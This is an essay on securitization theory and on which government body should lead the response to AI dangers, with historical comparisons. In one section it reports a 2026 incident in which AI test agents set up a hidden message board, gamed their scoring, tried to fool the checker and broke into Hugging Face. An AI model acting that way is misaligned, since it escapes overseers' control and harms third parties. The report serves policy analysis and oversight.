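Some scientists saw the danger of an atomic arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the new weapon, and both refused. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many more people called for international control or even a world government.

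In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to run uranium mining and the most dangerous nuclear plants. Countries would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because much of the work that leads to a bomb also has peaceful uses.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line quoted in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025). Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and said no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

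The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any inspections. Each plan would have left the other side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and give up their own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed without a reliable way to check that nobody else was building a bomb. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets could still block it in the Security Council, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

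Sears's three conditions were all unfavourable. The wartime alliance was breaking up, and the American atomic monopoly was bound to end. The scientists who argued for international control had less influence than the officials and officers who wanted to keep the American advantage. Those officials and officers were also fighting over who should run atomic energy at home. As for leaders' beliefs, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, an author's summary of a recent journal article, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" of the case for international control. Stalin apparently never considered it.

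The case fits the theory, but it doesn't show that describing the danger differently would have changed the outcome. Baruch spoke in the name of humanity while defending a plan that let the United States keep its bombs for the time being. The delegates also had to judge what each side would gain, whatever words it used. If Stalin was never interested, a more generous American offer might have failed too. Rivalry could have produced both the nationalist arguments and the deadlock.

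*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but places more weight on timing. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had organized their defences around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent. If so, each generation may benefit from taking a risk that will eventually bring disaster on a later one. Surveys from the 1980s found that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. The article suggests that AI companies and governments could face a similar temptation, since each more powerful system might look worth the risk.

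Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also use ideas about time to explain the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change. They consider the existing explanations disparate and improvised. National rivalry is clearly one obstacle to action on global dangers, but friendlier great powers might still put off dealing with a danger that seems remote.

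The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that the great powers can reach an agreement, though national interest helped. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it didn't want such cheap weapons to spread to its enemies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this decision to argue that protecting the nation can be a first step towards protecting everyone. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which shows that a treaty also needs a way to check that countries comply.

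### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted governments to adopt a policy of "existential security", aimed at the survival of humankind. Lewis-Jones explains that this differs from national security because it guards against the collapse of advanced civilization, though the two often overlap. In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry credit Sears with being among the first to think carefully about what security means for dangers on this scale, but they doubt that governments can simply replace the nation with humanity and leave the rest of security politics unchanged.

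One worry about calling something a threat to humanity is who gets to define humanity and its interests. People have often used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude others, as when colonizers classed some peoples as savages. Treating everyone as a single endangered species can also hide that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. Powerful countries might then present their own interests as everyone's.

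Hobson and Corry also worry about combining risk with threat, which Corry had earlier separated. Emergency powers are tolerable partly because a threat eventually passes. There will always be risks, so a government that used emergency powers against every condition that might one day lead to extinction would have no reason to stop. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that only extensive surveillance and policing would prevent it. They fear that existential security could become the responsibility of "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies.

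This argument is about what could happen, and Bostrom's scenario is hypothetical. But the events of 1946 lend it some support, because the Soviets had reason to suspect that a plan offered on behalf of humanity would preserve an American advantage. The objection applies to national security too, since a national elite can also claim to speak for people it never consulted. Hobson and Corry give a good reason to ask who wrote a proposal and whether others can change it. By that standard, a statement agreed between Chinese and Western scientists has a better claim to speak for humanity than a plan drafted by one government. Hobson and Corry do not show, however, that humanity would be safer if nobody tried to protect it as a whole.

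### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and to far exceed human abilities soon afterwards. He thought the first country with such systems could gain a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.

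Aschenbrenner was most worried that China or another adversary would steal the weights of a model capable of automating AI research. He thought private companies could not protect such models and should not be in charge of them. He predicted that the US government would take over in what he called "the Project", and urged it to prepare.

Aschenbrenner also made a safety argument for a large American lead. If the United States were only a month or two ahead of China, it could not risk slowing down at the most dangerous moment. With a lead of a year or two, it could spend an extra six months making sure the technology was under control. He took the danger of losing control seriously, but he thought researchers could solve the problem given enough time. He dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way".

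Critics who draw on Sears reply that Aschenbrenner turned a danger to everyone into a contest between two countries. They point out that he used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. By their count, three of his seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. He did mention a duty to "all of humanity", but put the free world first. They also object that he presented the contest as inevitable when an influential essay can help cause one.

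Their best argument is that leaders would find it hard to slow down and use their lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted. To build that lead, they would have to convince the country that its survival depended on staying ahead, so any pause would look like giving up an advantage they had called vital. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after it became clear that Germany was not close to having one. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A rival might also attack first if it believed that American AI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless.

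Defenders of Aschenbrenner can answer that an agreement with China is no use if China breaks it, and that the critics have not shown how anyone would detect a secret project. They can add that his call for better security at AI companies makes sense on almost any view of the danger. The dispute depends mainly on whether researchers could make advanced AI safe within months, whether China would accept limits and keep to them, and whether a government that was ahead would slow down. Nobody has good evidence on any of these yet. The critics are right that a national race isn't the only option, but the history Sears studied gives little reason to expect the alternative to be easy.

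### What does a national emergency do to a global threat?

A president who declares a national emergency over AI makes the nation the referent object, at least in law. American emergency powers apply to companies, borders and money under US control, but they cannot close a laboratory in another country. An American declaration also doesn't need acceptance from people in China or Europe, even though their governments would have to help if the danger is global. When Sanders called a danger to humanity a national emergency, he also asked for international agreements, which a declaration cannot create.

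A national response may still protect people elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears biological attacks on its own territory. It might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology and make suppliers check orders for dangerous DNA sequences. These measures would make attacks less likely in other countries too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can help everyone, since making US AI companies guard their model weights to stop China copying them would also make the models harder for terrorists to get.

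Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think that the referent object matters less than how officials describe the threat and what they do about it. If officials describe the danger as AI that can escape anyone's control, China has a reason to cooperate because it faces the same danger. If they describe the danger as China, an agreement to slow down looks like a concession to the enemy. A president could easily cite both dangers in a declaration, because they might need the fear of China to win votes for limits on American companies. Chinese officials would then have to guess which danger the president actually feared.

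Foreign governments would probably learn more from the measures in an emergency declaration than from its wording. A halt to AI development that included the American government's own projects, and that foreign inspectors could check, would be a large enough sacrifice to be believable. If private companies had to stop while military laboratories carried on, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, when the United States asked others to give up the bomb before it gave up its own.

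## Why might it matter which body declares the emergency?

The measures that follow a declaration may depend on who chooses them. An intelligence service and a safety regulator could read the same report on a dangerous AI system, agree that it was an emergency, and respond differently. The Copenhagen School's theory does little to predict how their responses would differ, because it mostly concerns how people come to accept a claim.

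A speaker's standing helps explain why people believe a general about an invasion and a health minister about an epidemic. Suppose both warn about the same engineered virus and the public believes both. The general could respond with troops, secret intelligence and experience of planning against enemies, and the minister with laboratories, hospitals and inspectors. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that securitization theorists sometimes confuse the power to call something a threat with the power to deal with it.

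In the United States, presidents who declare a national emergency usually rely on someone else's assessment of the danger and then choose a department to run the response, as Biden chose the Treasury. A body can therefore influence an emergency without declaring it, by describing the danger or carrying out the measures. Other officials can declare some kinds of emergency themselves, as the health secretary can for public health.

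### Bigo and the daily work of security

The French political scientist Didier Bigo and like-minded scholars, sometimes called the Paris School, thought the Copenhagen School paid too much attention to politicians' speeches. They instead studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and the training, data and office routines that shape their work.

Bigo used two ideas from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, field and habitus. A field is a social space in which people use resources such as money, rank or expertise to compete for influence over a shared subject. A habitus is the set of lasting habits and assumptions that people acquire by working in a field. Bigo's "insecurity professionals" may compete for budgets and missions, but they all claim to know more about threats than outsiders do. Outsiders find this claim hard to challenge when it rests on data they cannot see.

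These professionals can also start treating new subjects as security issues without anyone declaring a threat to survival. Officers working on terrorism, drug trafficking, migration and asylum came to share meetings, files and methods, and began to treat the four as parts of one problem. Balzacq and his co-authors call this a "security continuum". They accept that such problems may be connected, but point out that viewing them as security issues can displace other views, such as one that starts from social inequality.

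Security professionals also differ from one another. Bigo's *The (in)securitization practices of the three universes of EU border control* compares navies, border guards and police, and database analysts, and argues that each group has its own practical sense of what controlling a border means. A naval crew deals with a boat at sea, whereas an analyst may flag a traveller before the journey starts. Handing AI to the army could likewise have different results from handing it to the NSA.

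The tools a body already uses also matter. Balzacq found that the EU's systems for exchanging police and border data helped create a new field of insecurity, and that linking the databases turned some officials into security professionals. Jef Huysmans, another scholar in this tradition, argues that technical systems often come before the political argument and shape it. For instance, an agency that already monitors computer networks will probably first notice an AI incident as a network intrusion.

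### Exception or routine?

The Copenhagen School looks for a break with normal rules, but Bigo and his colleagues think much of security happens without one. Tugba Basaran's research on the waiting zones where states hold travellers inside airports supports this view. The zones look like an exception to ordinary rights, but governments often set them up through ordinary laws, so an analyst who looked only for broken rules would miss them.

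Exception explains sudden change better than routine does. After the Paris attacks in November 2015, Hollande declared a state of emergency that gave French police powers they had lacked a week earlier, although their routines had not changed. Exception also explains why leaders make public claims about survival, since they need people to tolerate measures that would normally cause an outcry.

Routine better explains why measures grow slowly, outlast public interest and vary from one office to another. Biden's emergency over Chinese technology, whose renewals drew little attention, is a good example. But this approach can make security hard to distinguish from administration. If security is whatever security professionals do, a police force's payroll system might count as security. The approach also largely leaves out the audience's consent, which avoids the problem of measuring it but gives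 little sense of whether the public ever agreed.

The two accounts are compatible. A declaration can make new measures available, and the habits and tools of the body in charge then influence which ones it uses. If a security agency and a civilian regulator responded differently under similar declarations, the difference would come mainly from their routines.

### Five ways a body could shape the response

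Public bodies work under laws that set what they may order and what they must prove first. Officials therefore tend to describe a problem in terms that fit their powers, collect evidence that meets the legal test, and choose a measure they are allowed to use. Biden's order relied on a 1977 act that covers threats from abroad. Any president who uses that act has reason to stress the foreign side of an AI danger, rather than what a company did to the public, which a consumer-protection lawyer has reason to stress.

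Professional habits take effect before anyone consults a statute. People learn to recognize certain problems in training and are promoted for handling them well. When something unfamiliar happens, they place it in a category they know, which shapes the questions they ask and the remedies they consider. A counterintelligence officer who hears that an AI system broke into a company will probably ask who was behind it, while a safety engineer will ask which safeguard failed and whether it had nearly failed before.

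Intelligence agencies classify their assessments to protect sources such as intercepted messages and human informants. As a result, most scientists, journalists and companies cannot read the assessments or point out mistakes. Emergency measures may become secret too, because publishing an order could reveal the evidence behind it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) draws a related contrast between commercial AI, whose developers answer to regulators and public opinion, and state AI, whose developers answer to a secretive chain of command. These categories are theoretical, and the paper does not test them on actual programmes.

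Budgets and staff can keep an emergency going. The lead agency gets money for the new threat, hires specialists and signs contracts. The specialists write more reports about the threat, which support the next budget request, and after a few years many jobs depend on the emergency. Civilian bodies grow in the same way, so the choice of body matters for this reason only if security budgets are harder to cut than civilian ones. They may be, since many details of intelligence spending are secret and legislators fear being blamed for a future attack.

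Finally, officials consult their usual contacts when they write rules. The Treasury took public comments on its investment rules, which gave investors and their lawyers a chance to object. An intelligence agency is more likely to talk to defence contractors, allied services and researchers with security clearance. People in each group explain how a measure would burden them, and officials adjust it. Open consultation doesn't guarantee a better result, because a regulator that hears mostly from AI companies may write weak rules.

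### What should change under a security agency?

Together, the mechanisms lead to four expectations about how a security agency's lead would differ from a civilian one.

| Expectation | Why it might happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More secrecy | The agency classifies its evidence and consults people with clearance | Civilian bodies withhold just as many findings and orders about similar threats |
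| More focus on adversaries | The agency's powers and training concern opponents, often foreign ones | The agency gives as much attention to accidents and design flaws as a civilian body does |
| More control of access | The agency is used to sharing sensitive things only with trusted people | Civilian bodies limit who can use or study the technology just as tightly |
| Slower return to ordinary rules | Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger has passed, and staff and contracts depend on it | Emergency measures under security agencies end as soon as those under civilian bodies |

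Each expectation is a comparison, so a secretive security agency isn't enough by itself to confirm one. Civilian regulators also keep secrets, especially companies' trade secrets. The NSA has staff who defend networks as well as staff who spy, and the defenders have good reasons to publish warnings.

Two of the expectations need careful measurement. A civilian regulator that banned a model for everyone would control access very tightly. If the mechanisms hold, a security agency would instead let the government and a few partners keep the model while others lost it. The return to ordinary rules is also ambiguous. When Congress put Biden's investment limits into a statute, it gave them an ordinary legal basis but also made them likely to last longer. A fair test has to record separately when the emergency powers end and when the restrictions end.

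### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 illustrates these differences. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI.

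OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit flaws in software to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves they succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered that they shared a store of software packages and used it to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

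That search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the company's server share unrelated data, and another agent ran its own code on the servers. Roughly 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

The break-in and the message board are well documented, but the agents' motives are inferred from their written reasoning about their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face thought they wanted the test answers. Wijk and colleagues had far more of the agents' reasoning to work from, about 1,300 transcripts. But this was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which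 they call "often-unreliable", to analyse it, and they could not question the main model involved.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour over a set period and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that every important redaction was mentioned. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

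California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is pursuing both subjects in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

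### How four bodies would see it

A **prosecutor** such as Bonta sees such an incident as a case of a company misleading and endangering the public, so he needs to know what OpenAI's managers knew, promised and did. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office then served a subpoena (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He complains that OpenAI sent back little beyond public information and redacted messages.

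Bonta cannot order OpenAI to change anything himself, so he has asked a judge to do so under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is also seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. A federal criminal case would need other evidence, because the main US hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly gained unauthorized access. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. In CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), a former Justice Department official doubts that the law as written could support a charge, while another lawyer argues that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents.

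Consumer-protection lawyers usually deal with products that people can buy, which may also have led them to use the wrong word. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe a model under internal testing.

A **product-safety regulator** would probably treat the agents as a hazard that their maker failed to contain. Its inspectors would want to see the design of the test environment, the company's risk assessments and a full list of near misses, including the incidents OpenAI had not disclosed. Such regulators can often act without proving that anyone meant harm, and they can typically recall a product or keep it off the market until the maker fixes it. A recall would have done little in July, because the main model was not for sale. The regulator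 would have needed power over experiments, which is closer to what Sanders and Casar propose.

A **standards body** would look for technical causes that other companies could avoid, such as a package store that was not designed to keep its users apart and impossible tasks that gave agents a reason to cheat. Otto's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself blamed a systemic failure of security and of alignment, the work of making AI pursue its developers' goals. The body would want transcripts, system designs and a chance to repeat the test, changing one thing at a time. METR similarly wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

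A standards body could publish rules for isolating agents and checking that their tasks are possible. Companies could ignore these rules unless a law, regulator or contract made them binding. The standards body would also depend on companies for evidence. Commenters on a LessWrong post of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's control over the investigation. One called for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

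An **intelligence agency** would probably first investigate whether a foreign government had steered the agents, stolen the model or learned how to copy the attack, searching server logs and intercepted messages for evidence. It would also be interested in the previously unknown software flaw that the agents used. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report such flaws to the manufacturer or keep them for intelligence work. The NSA can warn companies and set requirements for the government's most sensitive networks, but it has no general power to tell OpenAI how to test a model.

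The METR investigators' account does not involve a foreign government, so an agency focused on finding one might overlook the faulty test. But it might also catch something other bodies would miss, such as a spy who had copied the agents' methods.

Only the prosecutor's part of this comparison rests on an actual response. The federal government said little about the incident at first. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was following it, while the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

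Bonta's complaint also shows that a body's role does not fully determine how it describes a danger. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI but later quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Senator Josh Hawley cited warnings about existential risk when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI's "reckless" decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A civilian official can describe AI as a threat to survival and still rely on subpoenas and fines.

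### Does the body matter, or the threat?

The biggest problem with the argument is that governments don't assign threats to agencies at random. A planned attack with nerve gas goes to a security agency, and a faulty toaster goes to a consumer regulator. The response to nerve gas will be more secretive, but it might be just as secretive if the consumer regulator ran it. This is a selection problem, because whatever leads a government to choose an agency may also lead it to choose particular measures.

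A simple comparison of secrecy rates could overstate the effect of which body is in charge. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that security agencies keep 60% of their orders secret and civilian bodies keep 20% secret. If civilian bodies would have kept 45% secret when handling the security agencies' cases, then 25 points of the 40-point gap come from the kind of threat and only 15 from the body in charge. Nobody can observe the 45%, because the civilian bodies didn't handle those cases.

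The published research makes it harder to tell whether the declaring body matters. Balzacq and his co-authors note that studies of securitization concentrate on successful cases. Warnings that failed, including those from security agencies, are therefore underrepresented, and a comparison of agencies based on these studies would mostly cover emergencies that were accepted as such.

A body's influence is also hard to separate from the president's. A president who sees AI mainly as a contest with China might put the Pentagon in charge and also demand secrecy and export controls. That view would then explain both the Pentagon's lead and the measures. Presidents can also tell a civilian body to keep secrets or a security agency to publish. Biden's investment order required the Treasury to take public comments, so the Treasury's habits cannot fully explain that openness. A body's own influence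 is easiest to see in the details that a president leaves open.

Some bodies don't fit neatly into either category. The Treasury, for example, is a civilian department that uses intelligence assessments in its work on the investment limits. Such cases can help separate the effect of classification from the effect of a body's habits. If a civilian body becomes secretive once it handles classified evidence, classification probably matters more than the body's identity. If it still publishes its reasons and consults widely, its habits may matter more.

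An ideal comparison would change only the body in charge and keep the threat, the president's instructions and the available powers the same. Researchers could approximate this by giving officials from different agencies the same file on an AI incident and asking each group to draft a response. They could also randomly assign some officials a file about an accident and others a file about a foreign attack. The exercise would show professional habits fairly well, but it could not reproduce the budget fights and political pressure of a real emergency.

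Real transfers of responsibility would be better evidence, provided they happened for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the threat had become. A court ruling or a change in the law might move a programme from a security agency to a civilian one while the technology stayed the same. Researchers could then check whether the number of published government orders, the targets of the measures, who had access and the length of the restrictions changed after the move. Governments have occasionally transferred responsibility for earlier technologies in this way, though seldom for reasons unrelated to the danger.

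## What happened when security and civilian bodies competed over earlier threats?

Americans have argued several times over whether military and intelligence agencies or civilian ones should control a dangerous technology. Congress put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy in 1946 and a civilian standards body in charge of securing most government computers in 1987. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department's arms-export office to the Commerce Department. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, by contrast, aid workers and health officials asked armies for help because they could not contain the disease.

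None of these cases is a clean test of the four expectations, but they show which habits survived a change of leadership.

### Atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

After Hiroshima, many people in Washington feared that someone would misuse atomic power or that the Soviet Union would learn how to build a bomb. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have set up a commission with sweeping powers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the army's wartime Manhattan Project, defended the bill before the House of Representatives, saying that only government control could prevent misuse. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant agreed and also defended the bill, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

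The War Department had drafted the bill, which according to the Nuclear Museum would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further work on atomic energy. Many scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the project's main sites, opposed military control and wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, a weapons plant there. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable.

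According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, policymakers had expected since the end of the war that a largely civilian commission would take over. They disagreed about how much influence military officers would have over it and how much secrecy researchers would have to accept. People often exaggerate the gap between the two sides by remembering the dispute as a fight between soldiers and civilians.

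President Harry Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival. Groves thought McMahon's bill was weak on security and objected to civilians holding the bombs. But Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred authority from the army to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive calls this a victory for supporters of civilian authority.

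The army's supporters had won several arguments. Groves and Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, the senators working on the bill changed the title of one section from the "dissemination" of information to "control of information". The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that McMahon's first version had emphasized research and openness. Last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets.

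The most unusual measure was a new legal category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power, unless the commission released it. A physicist's new idea about bombs was therefore secret as soon as the physicist had it, which lawyers call "born classified". Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

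The commission also built weapons. In its opening findings, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) called the bomb's military significance "evident" and said the effect of civilian uses could not yet be determined. Under civilian management, the stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950.

This case counts against the expectation that a security agency's lead brings more secrecy, because the civilian commission kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls and the new law made them permanent. The commission also focused on adversaries as much as an army would have, since its main product was a weapon for use against the Soviet Union. The government kept a monopoly on the key materials, and the law cut off even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Ordinary rules also returned slowly. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954,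 but restricted data is still a legal category today.

Civilian control made some difference to secrecy and a larger one to who held the weapons. In *Control of Information*, a paper on the commission's policy, officials warned of the dangers of "security blanketing" and said that non-critical information had to be made public. Wellerstein explains that under Truman the commission held almost the entire stockpile, because of fears that the military might use the bombs prematurely. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces obtained custody of nearly every weapon, although they still needed presidential authority to use one. Scientists had fought hardest for free exchange of research, but they got much less of it than they wanted.

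### Government computers, 1984 to 1989

In September 1984, President Ronald Reagan described another danger in a directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually known as NSDD-145. Computers and telephone networks were merging, and foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could intercept what passed through them. Reagan called this a "hostile intelligence threat". He was also concerned that someone who collected enough sensitive but unclassified information could work out classified facts from it.

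In computer security, the NSA competed with the National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department laboratory that wrote technical standards for civilian agencies. Reagan made the NSA's director responsible for reviewing and approving all government standards for computer security. The bureau could issue only standards approved by a steering group that the president's national security adviser chaired. The commerce secretary had no seat on that group, only on a lower committee run by a Pentagon official.

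Reagan also barred the NSA from inspecting another department's facilities without permission from that department's head, and private companies would receive encouragement and advice instead of orders. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, records their June testimony that the directive was a positive step towards a policy for protecting classified and sensitive information.

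In 1986 the steering group approved a *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which defined "sensitive" to include economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and many other kinds of government data. Officials from intelligence agencies also visited commercial database companies to ask about their foreign customers. Librarians, companies and members of Congress objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

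Congress then moved responsibility for unclassified federal systems' standards from the NSA to the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the following year. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the change, left the NSA in charge of standards for classified and military systems. Congress passed it against the wishes of the Reagan administration (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

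NIST had the authority but few cryptographers, and Congress had told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. In March 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that went much further. It set up a working group of three members from each agency to review NIST's plans for protecting sensitive data before the public saw them. If the agencies could not agree, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and it could then go to the president. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more authority than legislators had intended.

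The NSA's influence soon showed in NIST's work. In 1993 the government promoted Clipper, a new encryption standard that would let officials read messages using keys held in escrow by federal agencies. NIST issued the standard, but the NSA had designed its algorithm, which was classified. Diffie and Landau write that few adopted Clipper and that people generally considered it a failure.

This case is the best support so far for the expectations about adversaries and access. Under the NSA's lead, officials began by focusing on hostile intelligence services and ended up asking database companies about their users. Congress chose NIST partly to protect the privacy of people whose records the government held. Reagan's directive had addressed their privacy mainly by stating that existing privacy law still applied.

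The evidence on secrecy is more mixed. The published version of NSDD-145 is missing a paragraph. President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive in July 1990, and someone requested a copy of the replacement that September, but the National Security Council (1992) didn't release any of it until April 1992, and then only part. But the NSA also published practical advice. In 1987 its director, William Odom, issued the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee's guide to securing office computers, *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987), and let anyone use or quote it without restriction. The civilian body issued the standard that used a secret algorithm.

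Congress took only three years to reverse a policy it disliked and return to ordinary rules, and the reversal partly held. NIETP's *National Authority*, from the NSA's own training programme, explains that Bush's new directive made the agency's director responsible for "national security" systems. Reagan had given the director a role in all systems. The NSA kept its influence over the rest through advice, which was harder for Congress to see or repeal.

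### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption keeps messages secret from both thieves and governments. American intelligence agencies feared they would lose much of what they learned by intercepting messages if strong encryption products spread abroad. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), Clinton described a broader threat, writing that encryption used abroad could "jeopardize our foreign policy and national security interests" and that international criminals could use it to endanger Americans.

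Until 1996 the State Department treated nearly all encryption as a munition, and the NSA advised it on what to allow. Exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, rules better suited to weapons than to office software. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same product elsewhere. Software companies wanted their products moved to the Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses and normally had to consider whether buyers could get them elsewhere.

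Much of the dispute was about key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which Diffie and Landau estimate a personal computer in 1992 could try in about a month. A 56-bit key would take the same machine 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, about 5,500 years. Purpose-built computers were far faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used one to break a 56-bit key in less than three days.

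Commerce formally won control of encryption exports, except for encryption designed for military use. Clinton ordered the transfer on 15 November 1996, and it took effect on 30 December. He relied on a national emergency he had declared in 1994, after Congress let the main law on civilian exports lapse. A civilian department was therefore running ordinary trade controls under emergency powers, which it needed because of the lapsed law rather than any new danger from encryption.

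The security agencies gave up very little at first. The Department of State wrote in its *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) that the transfer of encryption products to Commerce "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Under the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Justice could review any licence application, and Justice gained a vote on export policy. Clinton exempted encryption from Commerce's usual rule about products available abroad, saying that officials could not discuss facts about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. If Commerce's controls later proved inadequate, the products could go back on the munitions list. Diffie and Landau add that the State Department staff who had handled encryption moved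 to Commerce along with the work.

The rules did change in one important way. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to read messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew this permission every six months by showing progress. Larger changes followed, as Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts:

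| Date | Body in charge | What companies could export to most countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | State, with NSA advice | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits, through a faster process |
| December 1996 | Commerce | 56-bit products, in return for work on key recovery |
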